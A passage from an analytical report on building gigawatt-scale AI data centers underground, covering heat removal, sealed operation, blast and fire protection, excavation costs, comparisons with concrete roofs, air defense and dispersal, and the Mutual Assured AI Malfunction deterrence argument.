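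| Air | 15 °C | 55,000 m³ per second | 70 shafts, each 10 m across, at 10 m per second |
| Water | 10 °C | 24 m³ per second | One pipe 4 m across, at 2 m per second |

Air cooling would need 70 shafts to bring air in and another 70 to let it out. Fans would also have to push the air past every bend, filter and blast valve. The Department of the Army warns that fans quickly become the largest extra load once the resistance exceeds about 5 inches of water (1.2 kPa). At that resistance, fans for a gigawatt site would draw about 100 megawatts.

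One megawatt of heat is a lot for an underground ventilation system to remove. *Future avenues for precision oscillation measurements with compact movable reactors* (2026) considers putting a small reactor beside JUNO, a neutrino laboratory deep underground in China. Removing one megawatt with air that warms by 10 degrees would take 324,000 cubic meters of air an hour, twice the laboratory's entire ventilation. About seven AI racks and their supporting equipment would use one megawatt.

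Chooz A, a French nuclear reactor that ran until 1991, produced about a gigawatt of heat in a cavern 150 meters underground and sent it out as steam. Steam carries roughly 50 times as much energy per kilogram as water warmed by 10 degrees. The coolant in a data center never gets hot enough to make steam, so it needs much larger pipes to remove the same amount of heat.

Water can carry the heat to the surface, but something there still has to absorb it. Cooling towers would evaporate 36,000 cubic meters of water a day to remove a gigawatt of heat, at about 2.4 megajoules per kilogram. The Department of the Army's planning figure of 55 cubic feet per megawatt-hour gives a similar total, 37,000 cubic meters. Towers also drain off some water to stop salts from building up, which often increases water use by a quarter or more.

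Liquid cooling inside the racks doesn't remove the need for equipment on the surface, because the computers still produce the same amount of heat. Verne's data center in former military tunnels near Pori, Finland, is moving from air to liquid cooling, which could cut its cooling energy by 10 percent, according to TechHQ's *Verne Global transitions its Finnish underground data center to liquid cooling*. A buried site gains mainly because many liquid-cooled AI racks can accept water at around 45 °C, so the surface equipment can often work without refrigeration.

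*Renaissance unveils subterranean data centre design* (Salivio, 2026) reports that a new American company plans to fit up to 1,000 megawatts of computers on 30 acres (12 hectares), without grid electricity or municipal water. These are untested design targets, and the announcement doesn't explain how the heat would leave. If air carried it away, the air would have to rise at almost half a meter per second over all 30 acres. Any power plant on the site would add more heat.

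### Why the rock cannot absorb it

Cool rock looks like a free heat sink, and for a few hours it is a fairly good one. The layer next to the wall then warms up, and new heat has to pass through it to reach cooler rock beyond. If the wall stays at a fixed temperature, the heat that enters each square meter is

q = k · ΔT / √(π · α · t)

Here k is the rock's conductivity, ΔT is how much warmer the wall is than the undisturbed rock, α is how fast temperature changes spread through the rock, and t is the time in seconds. The U.S. Army Corps of Engineers' *Heating, Ventilating, and Air Conditioning of Hardened Installations* (2003) gives values for greenstone that convert to about 2.5 watts per meter per degree for k and one millionth of a square meter per second for α. It is a reissued army manual that is no longer in force.

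With a wall 20 degrees warmer than the rock, the formula gives these results:

| Time | Heat absorbed per square meter | Wall area needed for one gigawatt |
|---|---|---|
| One day | 96 W | 10 km² |
| 30 days | 18 W | 57 km² |
| One year | 5 W | 200 km² |

Ten halls, each 300 meters long, 20 meters wide and 10 meters high, have a little under 0.2 square kilometers of walls, floors and ceilings. After a day, the surrounding rock would be absorbing heat at about 18 megawatts, and after a year at about one megawatt, a thousandth of the one-gigawatt load. Water flowing through the rock could carry away more, and heat spreads a little faster around corners, but neither is likely to make up the difference. Even if the heat spread evenly through a cubic kilometer of rock, a gigawatt would warm it by about 14 degrees a year.

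London's deep Underground lines have warmed by the same process at lower power. When engineers dug the tunnels, the air and surrounding clay were about 14 °C. The clay absorbed heat from the trains for decades, and parts of the Central and Bakerloo lines now exceed 30 °C, according to CIBSE Journal, a British magazine for building engineers.

Data Center Knowledge's *Tomorrow’s Data Centers Mother Nature Cools Best* claims that limestone can increase heat rejection by "4 to 500 percent" and smooth out peaks in the load. The rock can absorb short peaks in a small hall, but in the design the article describes, water from an aquifer removes far more of the heat than the rock does.

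*Field test of a steam condenser heat sink concept*, by Quinn, Aamot and Greenberg, describes an army experiment that piped exhaust steam from a power plant into rock tunnels. Tunnel walls heated to 100 °C by steam would transfer about four times as much heat into cool rock as walls at 35 °C, but a gigawatt data center would still need tens of square kilometers of tunnel wall within weeks.

### How long a sealed site can run

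*Sealed operation* means running a facility for a time with its openings to the surface closed. The heat then has to go into something already inside, usually a reservoir of cold water. One million cubic meters of water, warmed from 15 to 45 °C, absorbs a gigawatt of heat for about 35 hours. That much water would fill a tunnel 20 meters wide, 20 meters high and 2.5 kilometers long. This is more than the combined volume of all ten example halls.

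The Department of the Army's formula gives 33 hours for the same reservoir, and the manual subtracts another tenth because warm return water mixes with the cold. To limit the mixing, the U.S. Army Corps of Engineers recommends drawing water from the lowest point and returning it at the highest, since warm water tends to float.

Cutting the load extends the time at least in proportion. The rock also has longer to absorb heat, which matters most at very low loads.

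| Load | Water alone | Water and tunnel walls |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 MW | 35 hours | 36 hours |
| 500 MW | 70 hours | 73 hours |
| 100 MW | 15 days | 16 days |
| 10 MW | 145 days | About 200 days |

If half the reservoir's volume were ice, it would last much longer, about 93 hours at full load. But making the ice would take around 20 gigawatt-hours of electricity, as much as the campus uses in 20 hours, and refrigeration would have to run for years to keep it frozen. The Corps found that ice floats, packs together and jams at the end of the tunnel where it enters, and recommends a screw conveyor along the tunnel's full length to spread it.

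The data center also needs electricity. A buried grid cable may survive an attack, but a designer can't assume that it will. Supplying a gigawatt for 35 hours from batteries would take about 7,000 standard shipping containers of lithium-ion cells. With the lead-acid batteries in the Department of the Army's manual, the battery rooms would be five times as large as the reservoir.

Diesel fuel stores energy far more compactly, and engines would burn about 6,000 cubic meters of it a day to generate a gigawatt. But the engines need air, so the site is no longer fully sealed. By the Corps' figures, they would draw 1,900 to 3,300 cubic meters of air a second. They also put about 30 percent of the fuel's energy into their cooling water, which adds roughly 750 megawatts of heat. Engines tolerate warmer water than computers do, so the same water can cool the computers first, warming to 45 °C, and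 then the engines, warming to about 67 °C.

An underground reactor needs no air but makes the heat problem worse. A typical reactor that supplies a gigawatt of electricity gives off about two gigawatts of waste heat, and a sealed site would have to store that heat too.

The operator also has to decide when to close the openings. The Department of the Army asks when an unexplained loss of grid power should count as an attack. An operator who closes them at every power cut uses up cold water that the site may need the next day. A cooling plant with 100 megawatts of spare capacity takes about 15 days to cool the full reservoir again while the computers run.

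### What a reduced load gives up

A training run, the long computation that produces an AI model, is easy to pause because the system regularly saves a checkpoint, a copy of the model and everything else needed to resume. A sudden stop loses the work done since the last checkpoint, usually minutes or hours, plus the time it takes to restart. A ten-day pause in a 90-day run also delays the finished model by ten days.

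Running at a tenth of the power is less useful, because a training run spread over all of a gigawatt campus's chips, about 500,000 in 7,000 racks, can't just continue on 50,000. Engineers would have to rearrange the model across the remaining chips, and the run would then go at a tenth of its former speed or less. It usually makes more sense to stop training and save the cold water for something else. Idle chips still draw power, so the operator has to switch them off.

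Operators should also send a copy of the checkpoint to another site. A checkpoint for a model with a trillion parameters might be about 14 terabytes, which a connection of 100 gigabits per second can send in about 20 minutes. An operator who sends copies every few hours can resume the run at another site with enough free chips.

An inference service answers users' requests with a finished model, so requests go unanswered every minute it is off. With a tenth of its computing capacity, it can serve a tenth of the requests, or answer more of them with a smaller and less capable model. The operator could keep government, hospital and payment services running and turn other users away. If training takes 70 percent of a campus's power, pausing it at the first warning makes the reservoir last almost five days instead of 35 hours, without affecting the inference service.

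### Fjords, mine water, towers and dry coolers

Deep, cold water beside the site is the best place to put the heat. Green Mountain, a Norwegian company, runs a data center in a former NATO ammunition store on a fjord near Stavanger. It draws seawater at 8 °C through pipes that reach 100 meters down. The water flows by gravity into a basin inside, and titanium heat exchangers pass heat to it from a closed freshwater circuit. The company has two complete cooling systems, and either can carry the load alone.

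Lefdal, the former olivine mine described earlier, works in much the same way, with two separate pipelines from the fjord. Lefdal Mine Datacenter guarantees a power usage effectiveness (PUE) of 1.15. PUE is the site's total power divided by the power its computers use, so cooling and other overheads add at most 15 percent to the computers' power use. One level has 12 heat exchangers of 7.5 megawatts each, or 90 megawatts in all, according to BeBeez. Capacity Media's *Data Centre of the Month* rates that level at 80 megawatts, so at full load it could lose one exchanger but not two.

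Seawater cooling also uses little electricity. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) reports that Microsoft's Project Natick, a sealed data center on the seabed at a depth of 11 meters, used 3 percent of its power for cooling. Warm seas can also work if the racks can be cooled with water at 45 °C, so the coast of Fujairah is more promising than its climate suggests.

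A lake releases the heat to the air through its surface. If each square meter loses about 40 watts for every degree above the lake's normal temperature, a gigawatt of heat would keep 5 square kilometers of water 5 degrees warmer than normal. The underground lake at Boyers has no wind or open sky above it, so it depends more on fresh inflow and cool rock.

Mines usually drain too little water to cool a large data center. Physics experiments in the Kamioka mine in Japan use an underground stream for cooling. *IsoDAR@KamLAND* (2017), a design for another experiment there, needs 5 cubic meters of water a minute to remove 3.5 megawatts of heat. The water would leave 10 degrees warmer, possibly too warm to release into the river, so the design allows for a cooling tower outside. Removing a gigawatt of heat this way would take almost 300 times as much water.

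Aquifers can store a large amount of cold. According to *Computing Facilities Can Save Big and Keep Cool by Looking Underground*, from the US energy laboratory NLR, underground storage can reach terawatt-hours, and one terawatt-hour would cool a gigawatt campus for six weeks. However, it is difficult to pump the water out fast enough. If a good well yields 50 liters a second, the campus needs about 480 wells to draw the cold water and a similar number to return it. NLR also explains that cold outdoor air recharges the store, so the site still needs cooling equipment on the surface, though it could run without that equipment during an attack.

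The table scales working systems, and the tower planned for Kamioka, up to one gigawatt. Real designs would use larger units, so the numbers are only a guide to size.

| Method | Example | For one gigawatt | What remains at the surface |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fjord or sea | Lefdal: 12 exchangers, 90 MW | About 130 exchangers | Intake and outlet, mostly under water |
| Aquifer | Equinix, Amsterdam: 12 MW | About 80 such systems | Wellheads and recharging plant |
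| Boreholes in the ground | Epic Systems, Wisconsin: over 6,000 holes, 3.5 MW data center | Up to 1.7 million holes | Little, but pipes lie under a very large area |
| Cooling towers | Kamioka design: one tower of 4.2 by 6.8 m, 3.5 MW | About 290 towers | Towers, fans and water supply |
| Air-cooled chillers | OSL-Hamar, Norway: 71 chillers, 90 MW | About 790 chillers | Everything, in open air |

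The Amsterdam and Wisconsin figures come from CleanTechnica's *Can Geothermal Cooling Tame Data Centers Energy Appetite* (2025). The Wisconsin boreholes also heat and cool the rest of a large office campus, so 1.7 million is too high for a data center alone. The chiller count, from the International Institute of Refrigeration's *Member news*, is for an ordinary surface site.

Cooling systems that use towers or air-cooled equipment leave the most machinery in the open. Air-cooled chillers, and the simpler dry coolers that blow air over pipes of warm water, need free airflow on all sides, so a thick roof would stop them from cooling properly. Dry coolers also can't cool water below the temperature of the air, which can exceed 45 °C in the Gulf in summer. Cooling towers take up less ground and need about half as much air, but they stop working if the water supply fails.

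The Corps describes cooling towers built to survive attack, with thick reinforced concrete cylinders and water storage basins in a protected room underneath. During an attack, the fans shut down and stored water cools the halls. Crews then flush out the dust and restart the towers. This design would be sensible for the part of a data center that has to keep running, but building it for a whole gigawatt campus would be a huge project.

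### Protecting what passes through the rock

The Department of the Army's manual matches the cooling system to the strength of the bunker. A facility that must survive blast pressures of tens of pounds per square inch (psi) can keep using outside air. At hundreds of psi, it should bring in air only for people and engines, and send the rest of its heat to an internal reservoir during an attack. At thousands of psi, it should close completely. The manual's reason is that cooling needs 50 to 100 times as much air as the engines burn, and such large openings are about ten times as hard to protect. For the gigawatt campus, cooling the computers alone needs closer to 20 or 30 times as much air as the engines burn, but the conclusion is the same.

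In experiments, diesel engines ran almost unaffected through pressure pulses of several hundred pounds per square inch, as long as the pulse reached the intake and exhaust at the same time. Fans, radiators, cooling towers and flexible duct joints are much weaker. Putting the generators in a deep cavern but leaving their radiators outside therefore exposes the more fragile equipment.

Fordow's shafts gave attackers a way past the rock, and any vertical shaft that opens straight into a hall has the same weakness. Designers can place the shaft to one side of the hall and end it in a pit, with a horizontal tunnel running to the hall from partway up the shaft. Debris then falls into the pit, and nothing can travel in a straight line from the surface to the hall. Bends stop fragments well but remove only a small part of a long blast wave's pressure, so the ducts still need blast valves. Each sharp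 bend also resists the airflow. With air moving at 10 meters per second, one bend in every shaft of a gigawatt air system would require 5 or 6 megawatts of fan power.

Air intakes must also close to keep out fumes. The Corps notes that gas from a conventional explosion can be 60 to 70 percent carbon monoxide, and that air containing 0.5 percent carbon monoxide can kill within an hour.

The Corps recommends at least two air intakes, as far apart as possible, each large enough for the whole facility. Several smaller openings may be better for a data center. Suppose each shaft has an 80 percent chance of surviving, independently of the others. With two full-size shafts, the site has a 96 percent chance of keeping full capacity and a 4 percent chance of having none. Six shafts that each carry a quarter of the load need less total capacity than two full-size shafts, and give a 90 percent chance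 of full capacity and a 99.8 percent chance of at least half. Real attacks don't damage shafts independently, so the openings also need to be far apart, with different terrain between them.

At a portal, two heavy doors in series form a lock. Staff open only one at a time, so the tunnel is never open all the way through. A lock for people can be a few meters long, but one for a truck carrying racks has to be longer than the truck.

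Pipes and cables are easier to protect than air shafts because they are smaller and can run underground for kilometers. The main ones should follow at least two separate routes into the rock, and each route should be able to carry the essential load alone. A second pipe in the same trench helps if a joint fails, but a landslide or a bomb could break both pipes. Water pipes also need surge tanks, because a pressure pulse that enters an open intake can travel along the pipe at more than a kilometer per second and burst a heat exchanger.

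A buried 400-kilovolt cable circuit can carry roughly a gigawatt, so one circuit could supply the campus and a second could serve as a backup. Large transformers are harder to replace than cables because manufacturers can take two years or more to deliver one. An operator can keep spares in a cavern, but each may weigh more than 200 tonnes, and the tunnel and its doors have to be big enough to bring it out.

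Cooling equipment that must stay outside can be split into separate groups, with earth banks between them and separate pumps, pipes and power for each. A campus that needs ten groups and has twelve can lose any two and keep working. Spreading the groups out also keeps one fire from reaching them all, but it requires longer pipes and leaves more ground to guard.

To plan against functional defeat, a designer can list everything the halls need, how much of it the site stores, and how long a repair outside would take. The site fails if any one store runs out before the repair is done. If crews need ten days to restore cooling and the reservoir lasts 35 hours at full load, the operator has to cut the load to about 15 percent to make the water last, even with a month of fuel on site. Repair crews, spare parts and clear roads also belong on the list.

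### Fire, smoke and battery gas

Blast doors and valves also trap smoke from a fire inside. An ordinary data center can have roof vents to release smoke, and firefighters can enter from several sides. In a sealed cavern, smoke spreads along the tunnels people need to escape through, and fans may carry it into rooms that aren't burning.

The main defense against fire is to keep it small. The Department of the Army recommends dividing floors into areas of no more than about 230 square meters, with walls that resist fire for two hours and doors and duct dampers that close automatically. Including aisles, the racks of a gigawatt campus might cover 30,000 square meters, or 130 such areas, each with about 54 racks. Operators prefer larger halls, but smaller areas would also limit how many racks one fire, leak or roof fall could stop.

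The Corps calls for smoke control systems that can clear the air after a fire. Staff can't use them without opening the site's shafts, so during an attack they may have to close off the burning area and abandon it. Filling equipment cabinets with nitrogen or carbon dioxide prevents some fires, but a leak can suffocate staff.

Lead-acid batteries are also a hazard because they release hydrogen while charging, which can ignite once it makes up about 4 percent of the air. The Department of the Army limits hydrogen to a quarter of that level and recommends devices that turn it into water. The Corps allows a sealed battery room to recirculate its air only if charging stops or equipment removes the hydrogen.

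Lithium-ion cells normally release no gas, but a damaged or overheated cell can catch fire, ignite neighboring cells, and give off hydrogen, carbon monoxide and toxic fluorides. In September 2025 a lithium-ion battery fire at a South Korean government data center in Daejeon burned for about 22 hours and took more than 600 government systems offline. Batteries in an underground data center should have their own chambers, away from the halls and exits, with a separate exhaust duct.

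Ordinary breathing is a much smaller concern. The air in a small, crowded refuge goes bad within days, but a hundred people in the ten example halls would take more than four months to raise carbon dioxide to 1 percent, the level at which the Department of the Army expects breathing to quicken.

### Water, falling rock and ways out

The pipes that cool a one-gigawatt data center can also flood it. If a main carrying 24 cubic meters of water a second broke open inside the ten example halls, the water would rise by 2.4 centimeters a minute and reach the lowest equipment in many racks within ten minutes. Large pipes should therefore run in separate tunnels below the halls, with valves that close automatically when inflow and outflow no longer match. Some cooling systems run below atmospheric pressure, so a small leak near the electronics draws air in instead of letting water out.

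ABB, which supplied equipment to Lefdal, says the data center needs no powerful pumps to lift fjord water to the heat exchangers because it is below sea level. For the same reason, water from a broken intake could keep filling the mine unless a valve or a watertight door stopped it.

Groundwater seeps in slowly but continuously. Ground shock can open cracks that let in more water, and a power failure may have stopped the pumps at the same time. The Department of the Army advises letting seepage drain by gravity into an underground reservoir large enough to hold all the water that collects while the facility is sealed. According to TechTarget's *Benefits and challenges of underground data centers*, underground sites typically use more energy than surface ones to maintain air quality.

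Drying out an old underground space can take longer than fitting out a data hall. In one conversion the Corps describes, dehumidifiers ran in a former underground cold store for 630 days and removed about 1,600 tonnes of water before the humidity settled at 40 percent. A government that plans to move servers into a disused mine in an emergency should start preparing the mine years ahead.

Steel bolts and mesh hold up the roof, but damp air corrodes them, and warm halls put the rock under new stress. Heating the surface of granite by 20 degrees puts it under roughly 10 megapascals of compression. Sound rock can bear many times that, but already cracked slabs may come loose. Operators need to inspect the roof and monitor it with sensors that detect movement, so they can't fill the space above the racks with pipes and cable trays.

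Staff need at least two ways out that don't share a tunnel, a portal or a ventilation system. The second route can be a narrow shaft with a ladder, as long as people can open it from inside after the ground has shifted. Walking a kilometer of clear tunnel takes about 15 minutes, and much longer in smoke, so each person needs breathing equipment nearby.

If both routes are blocked, people have to wait for rescuers. U.S. rules require refuges in underground coal mines to supply breathable air for 96 hours. A data center that might face repeated attacks should have more than that, because rescuers may not be able to start digging until the attacks stop.

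## What a buried gigawatt costs, and what else the money could buy

A cost estimate for a cavern starts with the volume of rock to be excavated, though doors, refuges and spare shafts also add to the price. A one-gigawatt campus requires excavating between about half a million and 4 million cubic meters, depending mostly on how much of the supporting equipment goes underground with the computers.

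### The volume of rock

The earlier figure of 7,000 racks is based on 100 kilowatts per rack. Power per rack is rising, and in 2025 Nvidia announced a design that draws 600 kilowatts. The low case below uses 200 kilowatts, which halves the number of racks.

The low case puts pumps, heat exchangers, switchgear and batteries in the rock and leaves the generators outside. The high case also buries transformers, several hundred diesel generators and the reservoir that could absorb a gigawatt of heat for 35 hours.

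Tunnels and shafts can take as much digging as the rooms they serve. Jurong Rock Caverns, an oil store beneath the seabed off Singapore, holds 1.47 million cubic meters, but Amberg Engineering's *Jurong Rock Cavern* puts the total excavation at about 3 million. The high case uses that ratio, about two cubic meters of excavation for each cubic meter of usable space.

| | Low case | High case |
|---|---|---|
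| Racks | 3,500 | 7,000 |
| Data hall floor, with aisles | 18,000 m² | 42,000 m² |
| Floor for other equipment | 30,000 m² | 80,000 m² |
| Average height | 8 m | 12 m |
| Volume of the rooms | 380,000 m³ | 1.5 million m³ |
| Tunnels and shafts | 120,000 m³ | 1.5 million m³ |
| Cold-water reservoir | None | 1 million m³ |
| Total | 500,000 m³ | 4 million m³ |

Denser racks, at 600 kilowatts each, would reduce the cavern's floor area in the low case only from 48,000 to about 36,000 square meters, because the pumps and switchgear would still have to serve a gigawatt.

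### What a cubic meter costs

Jurong cost 950 million Singapore dollars, about $760 million when it opened in 2014. Lim (2014), reporting for Channel NewsAsia, puts the excavated volume at 3.5 million cubic meters, which is larger than Amberg Engineering's figure. Each cubic meter cost $215 to $250, depending on which volume is right.

Estimates from Hong Kong are similar. CEDD's *Hong Kong Underground Space Study Executive Summary*, from a government study that followed a 2009 policy speech, gives HK$1,500 to HK$2,000 per cubic meter ($190 to $260) for digging and temporary support. A permanent concrete lining raises the total to HK$2,500 to HK$3,500 ($320 to $450). Neither range includes the contractor's costs for setting up and running the site.

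A few large halls are much cheaper to dig than many narrow ones with the same total volume. A decades-old publication on the website of NFF (2020), the Norwegian tunneling society, gives $600 per meter for a tunnel with a cross-section of 10 square meters and $1,200 per meter for one of 70, or about $60 and $17 per cubic meter. Nobody could dig at those prices now, but the comparison between them is still useful. A designer worried about nuclear weapons wants narrow halls, and so has to pay more for the same space.

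Construction prices have risen a lot since these projects. A reasonable range today is from $300 per cubic meter for good rock with bolts and sprayed concrete to $1,000 for poor rock with a full lining and all site costs. Digging would then cost $150 million in the low case and $4 billion in the high case.

Extra depth adds little to the cost. If two access tunnels slope down at 1 in 10, putting the halls 50 meters deeper takes another kilometer of tunnel, which would cost roughly $20 million to $70 million. By the earlier estimate, a lining protects against a GBU-57 about as well as 6 more meters of rock, but it costs far more. At Hong Kong's prices, lining the rooms in the high case would cost about $200 million to $300 million, while 6 more meters of depth would cost less than $10 million. Linings are mainly worth the money for keeping water out, or where the hill is too low to provide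 enough rock cover.

### The rest of the bill

Only the first row of the next table is based on real projects. The other rows are rough guesses at what a buried campus needs in addition to an ordinary campus's equipment. The low case for cooling adds a fifth to a plant that might cost $1.5 billion, and the high case adds a second complete plant at $2 billion.

| Extra cost, in billions of dollars | Low case | High case |
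|---|---|---|
| Digging and rock support | 0.15 | 4.0 |
| Portals, shafts, blast doors and valves | 0.05 | 0.5 |
| Ventilation, drainage and fire walls | 0.1 | 0.6 |
| Shock mounts | 0 | 0.2 |
| Spare and protected cooling | 0.3 | 2.0 |
| Buried power lines and spare transformers | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| Allowance for overruns | 0.2 | 3.2 |
| Total | 1.0 | 11.3 |

The allowance is 25 percent in the low case and 40 percent in the high case, which is normal for caverns. Singapore's Jurong project cost 36 percent more than its original budget, which was 700 million Singapore dollars according to the speech *Minister Lim Hng Kiang at the Ground-breaking Ceremony*.

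The estimated cost of Hong Kong's current project to move the Sha Tin sewage works into a hill has risen from HK$30 billion (Kao, *Hong Kong sewage plant to move into caverns in 11-year plan*) to between HK$40 billion and HK$50 billion, or $5.1 billion to $6.4 billion (The Standard, *Robot sniffs at caverns set for sewage work*). The main caverns have a volume of 2.3 million cubic meters (Drainage Services Department, *Relocation of Sha Tin Sewage Treatment Works to Caverns*), so at the later estimate the whole project costs $2,200 to $2,800 per cubic meter of cavern. At that rate, 4 million cubic meters would cost $9 billion to $11 billion, close to the high total above. The match is partly luck, because the Hong Kong estimate also includes the cost of a sewage plant.

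### Do the chips make digging cheap?

People who favor burial often argue that AI chips cost so much that the cost of digging hardly matters. The Straits Times puts the cost of the UAE's first gigawatt at $30 billion but doesn't specify what that covers. If it includes the computers, and they make up the usual two thirds, they cost $20 billion and everything else costs $10 billion. In August 2025, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, gave a higher figure of $50 billion to $60 billion per gigawatt, including about $35 billion for Nvidia's products.

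| Share of | Digging alone | All extra costs |
|---|---|---|
| $10 billion (buildings, power and cooling) | 2–40% | 10–113% |
| $30 billion (UAE's first gigawatt) | 0.5–13% | 3–38% |
| $55 billion (middle of Huang's range) | 0.3–7% | 2–21% |

The argument holds for digging in good rock, but not for the whole package in the high case, which would more than double the cost of the buildings, power and cooling. Denis Patrikeyev estimates that burial adds 30 to 40 percent in Russia. If that excludes the computers, it would come to $3 billion to $4 billion, near the middle of the range here, so $3.5 billion is a fair planning figure.

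A premium of about 10 percent would be affordable for one important campus but not for a whole industry. In *The Compute Coalition*, Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy (2026) expect America's biggest technology companies to spend about $670 billion on computing clusters this year. A 10 percent premium on all of that would add about $67 billion, so any owner who buries data centers will have to choose which ones.

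### Old mines

Using an existing mine is the obvious way to avoid the digging. Limestone quarrying around Kansas City has left more than 2.3 million square meters of developed underground space, according to CEDD. That is about 19 times the floor area in the high case.

Scraping loose rock off the roof, bolting the roof, leveling the floor and adding drains might cost $300 to $1,000 per square meter, or $15 million to $120 million for the rooms in the table. If flooded workings could also serve as the reservoir, the total extra cost would fall from $1.0 billion to about $0.8 billion in the low case and from $11 billion to about $6 billion in the high case.

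The saving is small in the low case because cooling, power lines and doors cost the same in a mine as in a new cavern. The buyer also has to accept the rock cover the mine already has, because increasing it from 38 meters to 80 would be unreasonably expensive. A cheap mine far from a gigawatt of electricity and a large body of cold water may be worth less than an expensive site near both.

### The price of waiting

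According to the Norwegian figures, a crew on one tunnel face advanced 40 to 70 meters a week. At 40 meters a week, a crew digging a tunnel with a cross-section of 70 square meters would excavate 2,800 cubic meters a week. At that rate, six crews could dig the low case in 30 weeks, and ten crews would need about two years and eight months for the high case.

Real projects take longer. Jurong needed six years of planning and eight of construction, according to Chia's *Singapore digs deep to realise oil storage dream* (2014). It was originally due to open in 2011, but three caverns were still unfinished at the official opening in September 2014. Jurong was a difficult place to build because it lies in folded and faulted rock under the sea. But on land at Sha Tin, the first stage alone ran from February 2019 to April 2022, and it covered only the portal area, 350 meters of access tunnel and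 some roads, according to the Drainage Services Department's *PWP No. 4425DS*. Pionen took two and a half years for only 4,000 cubic meters, though its builders had to work under a church.

A new cavern on a good site would therefore likely take one to three years longer than a surface campus. A dry, well-surveyed mine might add almost no delay.

The cost of a year's delay depends on when the owner buys the chips. If an idle chip loses a quarter of its value in a year, $20 billion to $35 billion worth of chips sitting in a warehouse would lose $5 billion to $9 billion, which is more than the middle estimate for burial. An owner who orders the chips only when the halls are nearly ready avoids this loss and gets a newer generation for the same money.

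The owner still loses a year of business. OpenAI reportedly agreed to pay Oracle $300 billion over about five years for 4.5 gigawatts, or about $13 billion per gigawatt a year. If a quarter of that were profit, each year of delay would cost about $3 billion, nearly as much as the burial. It makes sense to run surface halls while crews dig, then put a later generation of chips in the cavern. A cavern can last for decades, but most owners replace AI chips after about five years, so the doors, floors and pipes should be large enough for racks that nobody has designed yet.

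### Two sellers' figures

Larry Hall owns Survival Condo, a Kansas company that sells space in bunkers. He told Semafor that building a data center in a new underground bunker costs more than $2,000 per square foot, twice as much as a new surface building, and takes more than three years. A surface data center takes one and a half to three years.

At $2,000 per square foot, the floor areas in the low and high cases would cost $1.0 billion and $2.6 billion, which is believable for the structure. But the article's example, a $200 million shelter the size of a city block, leaves out power, cooling and servers, which are where a gigawatt campus differs most from a bunker. The "twice as much" figure is also hard to use without knowing whether the surface price includes power and cooling, as data center prices usually do.

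Hall's experience is with a different kind of building from an AI campus. His cheapest quote was $45 million. According to an earlier Semafor article, that would buy 11 floors of living quarters and four data center floors, only one of which would operate at first. His designs copy the Atlas-F missile silo. None of the bunker builders interviewed for that article cited a completed project. Hall's price is a weaker guide to an AI campus than his time estimate, which is broadly consistent with the evidence from Jurong and Sha Tin but, if anything, optimistic.

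The Renaissance design puts 1,000 megawatts of computers on 30 acres. It comes from a company founded in 2026 that wants to license the idea. Thirty acres is 121,000 square meters, about the floor area in the high case, and the design could use several levels, so the area is sufficient. Heat is the bigger obstacle, as explained earlier.

The company also promises more than $100 billion in savings over 30 years, based on the Virginia market, according to Salivio. That figure is far too high if it refers to one campus. At $70 per megawatt-hour, the electricity to run and cool 1,000 megawatts of computers would cost about $22 billion over 30 years, so even free power would provide less than a quarter of the promised savings. The company is seeking its first agreements for early 2027, but it hasn't published a construction price or a cooling design, so buyers can't yet compare its offer with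 others.

### Spending the money above ground

Concrete is much cheaper than a cavern if the design threat is a drone. Covering the high-case floor area with a roof 1.4 meters thick, enough to stop the newest Gerans, would take about 170,000 cubic meters of concrete. At $1,000 per cubic meter, the roof would cost $170 million, and walls, columns and foundations might bring the total to $500 million. Steel mesh over the cooling yards could add $100 million.

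Air defense costs more, but it also protects the houses, power stations and airfields nearby, and a government can move it. A Patriot battery, the main American system against ballistic missiles, costs roughly $1 billion with a full set of missiles. Each of its newest interceptors costs about $4 million, so defenders need cheaper guns and interceptor drones to stop Shahed attack drones. A battery also needs trained crews every day of the year, and some weapons will still get through.

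Ten surface sites of 100 megawatts each would need more land, staff, substations and fiber than one large campus. If that adds 5 to 15 percent to the $10 billion for buildings, power and cooling, the extra cost is $0.5 billion to $1.5 billion. Dispersal suits services that answer users' requests, but it works less well for a large training run, whose chips have to exchange data constantly. At the UAE's price, the $3.5 billion for burial would instead buy a complete spare site of more than 100 megawatts, including chips.

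Murat Kantarcioglu, a computer scientist at Virginia Tech, told Semafor that the cheapest way to protect data alone is to keep copies in different regions. Customers often keep both copies in one region because moving data within it costs less. Some of Amazon's customers in Bahrain lost their data because they had done this.

The attacker's costs are tiny by comparison. The next table assumes that 20 drone hits on cooling and power equipment stop a gigawatt campus and that five stop a 100-megawatt site. It assumes that each drone costs $35,000 and that half of them arrive if there is no air defense. It also assumes that mesh doubles the number of drones needed and that a good air defense stops 90 percent of them.

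| Defense | Extra cost | Drones needed to stop the computing | What it takes to destroy most of the chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 40 ($1.4 million) | More drones, or a large fire |
| Concrete halls, mesh over cooling | $0.6 billion | 80 ($2.8 million) | Heavy missiles or guided bombs |
| Air defense | $2–3 billion | 200 ($7 million) | Several hundred drones, or missiles that get through |
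| Ten surface sites | $0.5–1.5 billion | 100 ($3.5 million) | Separate attacks on all ten |
| Burial under 80 m of rock, ordinary cooling outside | About $3.5 billion | 40 ($1.4 million) | Many GBU-57s, or a nuclear weapon |

The drone counts are only illustrative, but the pattern doesn't depend on them. Burial makes it extremely expensive for an attacker to destroy the chips, but adds almost nothing to the cost of interrupting service. An owner who mainly fears outages should spend first on spare cooling, repair crews and air defense.

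Burial costs about $2.9 billion more than the concrete halls, which already stop drones. For an owner who mainly fears losing the chips, the extra spending pays for itself if burial would save $20 billion to $35 billion worth of chips from a missile attack and the chance of such an attack during the building's life is above roughly 8 to 15 percent. Including the value of lost service would lower that threshold, and including the cost of delay would raise it. An operator in Abu Dhabi could reasonably put the risk that high, but one in Iowa probably couldn't.

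### Deterrence by sabotage

Burial also raises a strategic question between the United States and China. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and AI entrepreneur Alexandr Wang argued that a great power would sabotage a rival's attempt to build superintelligence, for fear of being permanently dominated. Superintelligence means AI far better than people at nearly every mental task. They called this standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. The sabotage could start with covert interference and cyberattacks and escalate to missile strikes on data centers. The threat of it is supposed to discourage both sides from racing.

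This works only if data centers stay vulnerable. In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, a reply to critics, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) expect them to. They call today's data centers "so large and heat-emitting that they cannot easily be placed underground", and add that hardening would take time and effort away from research.

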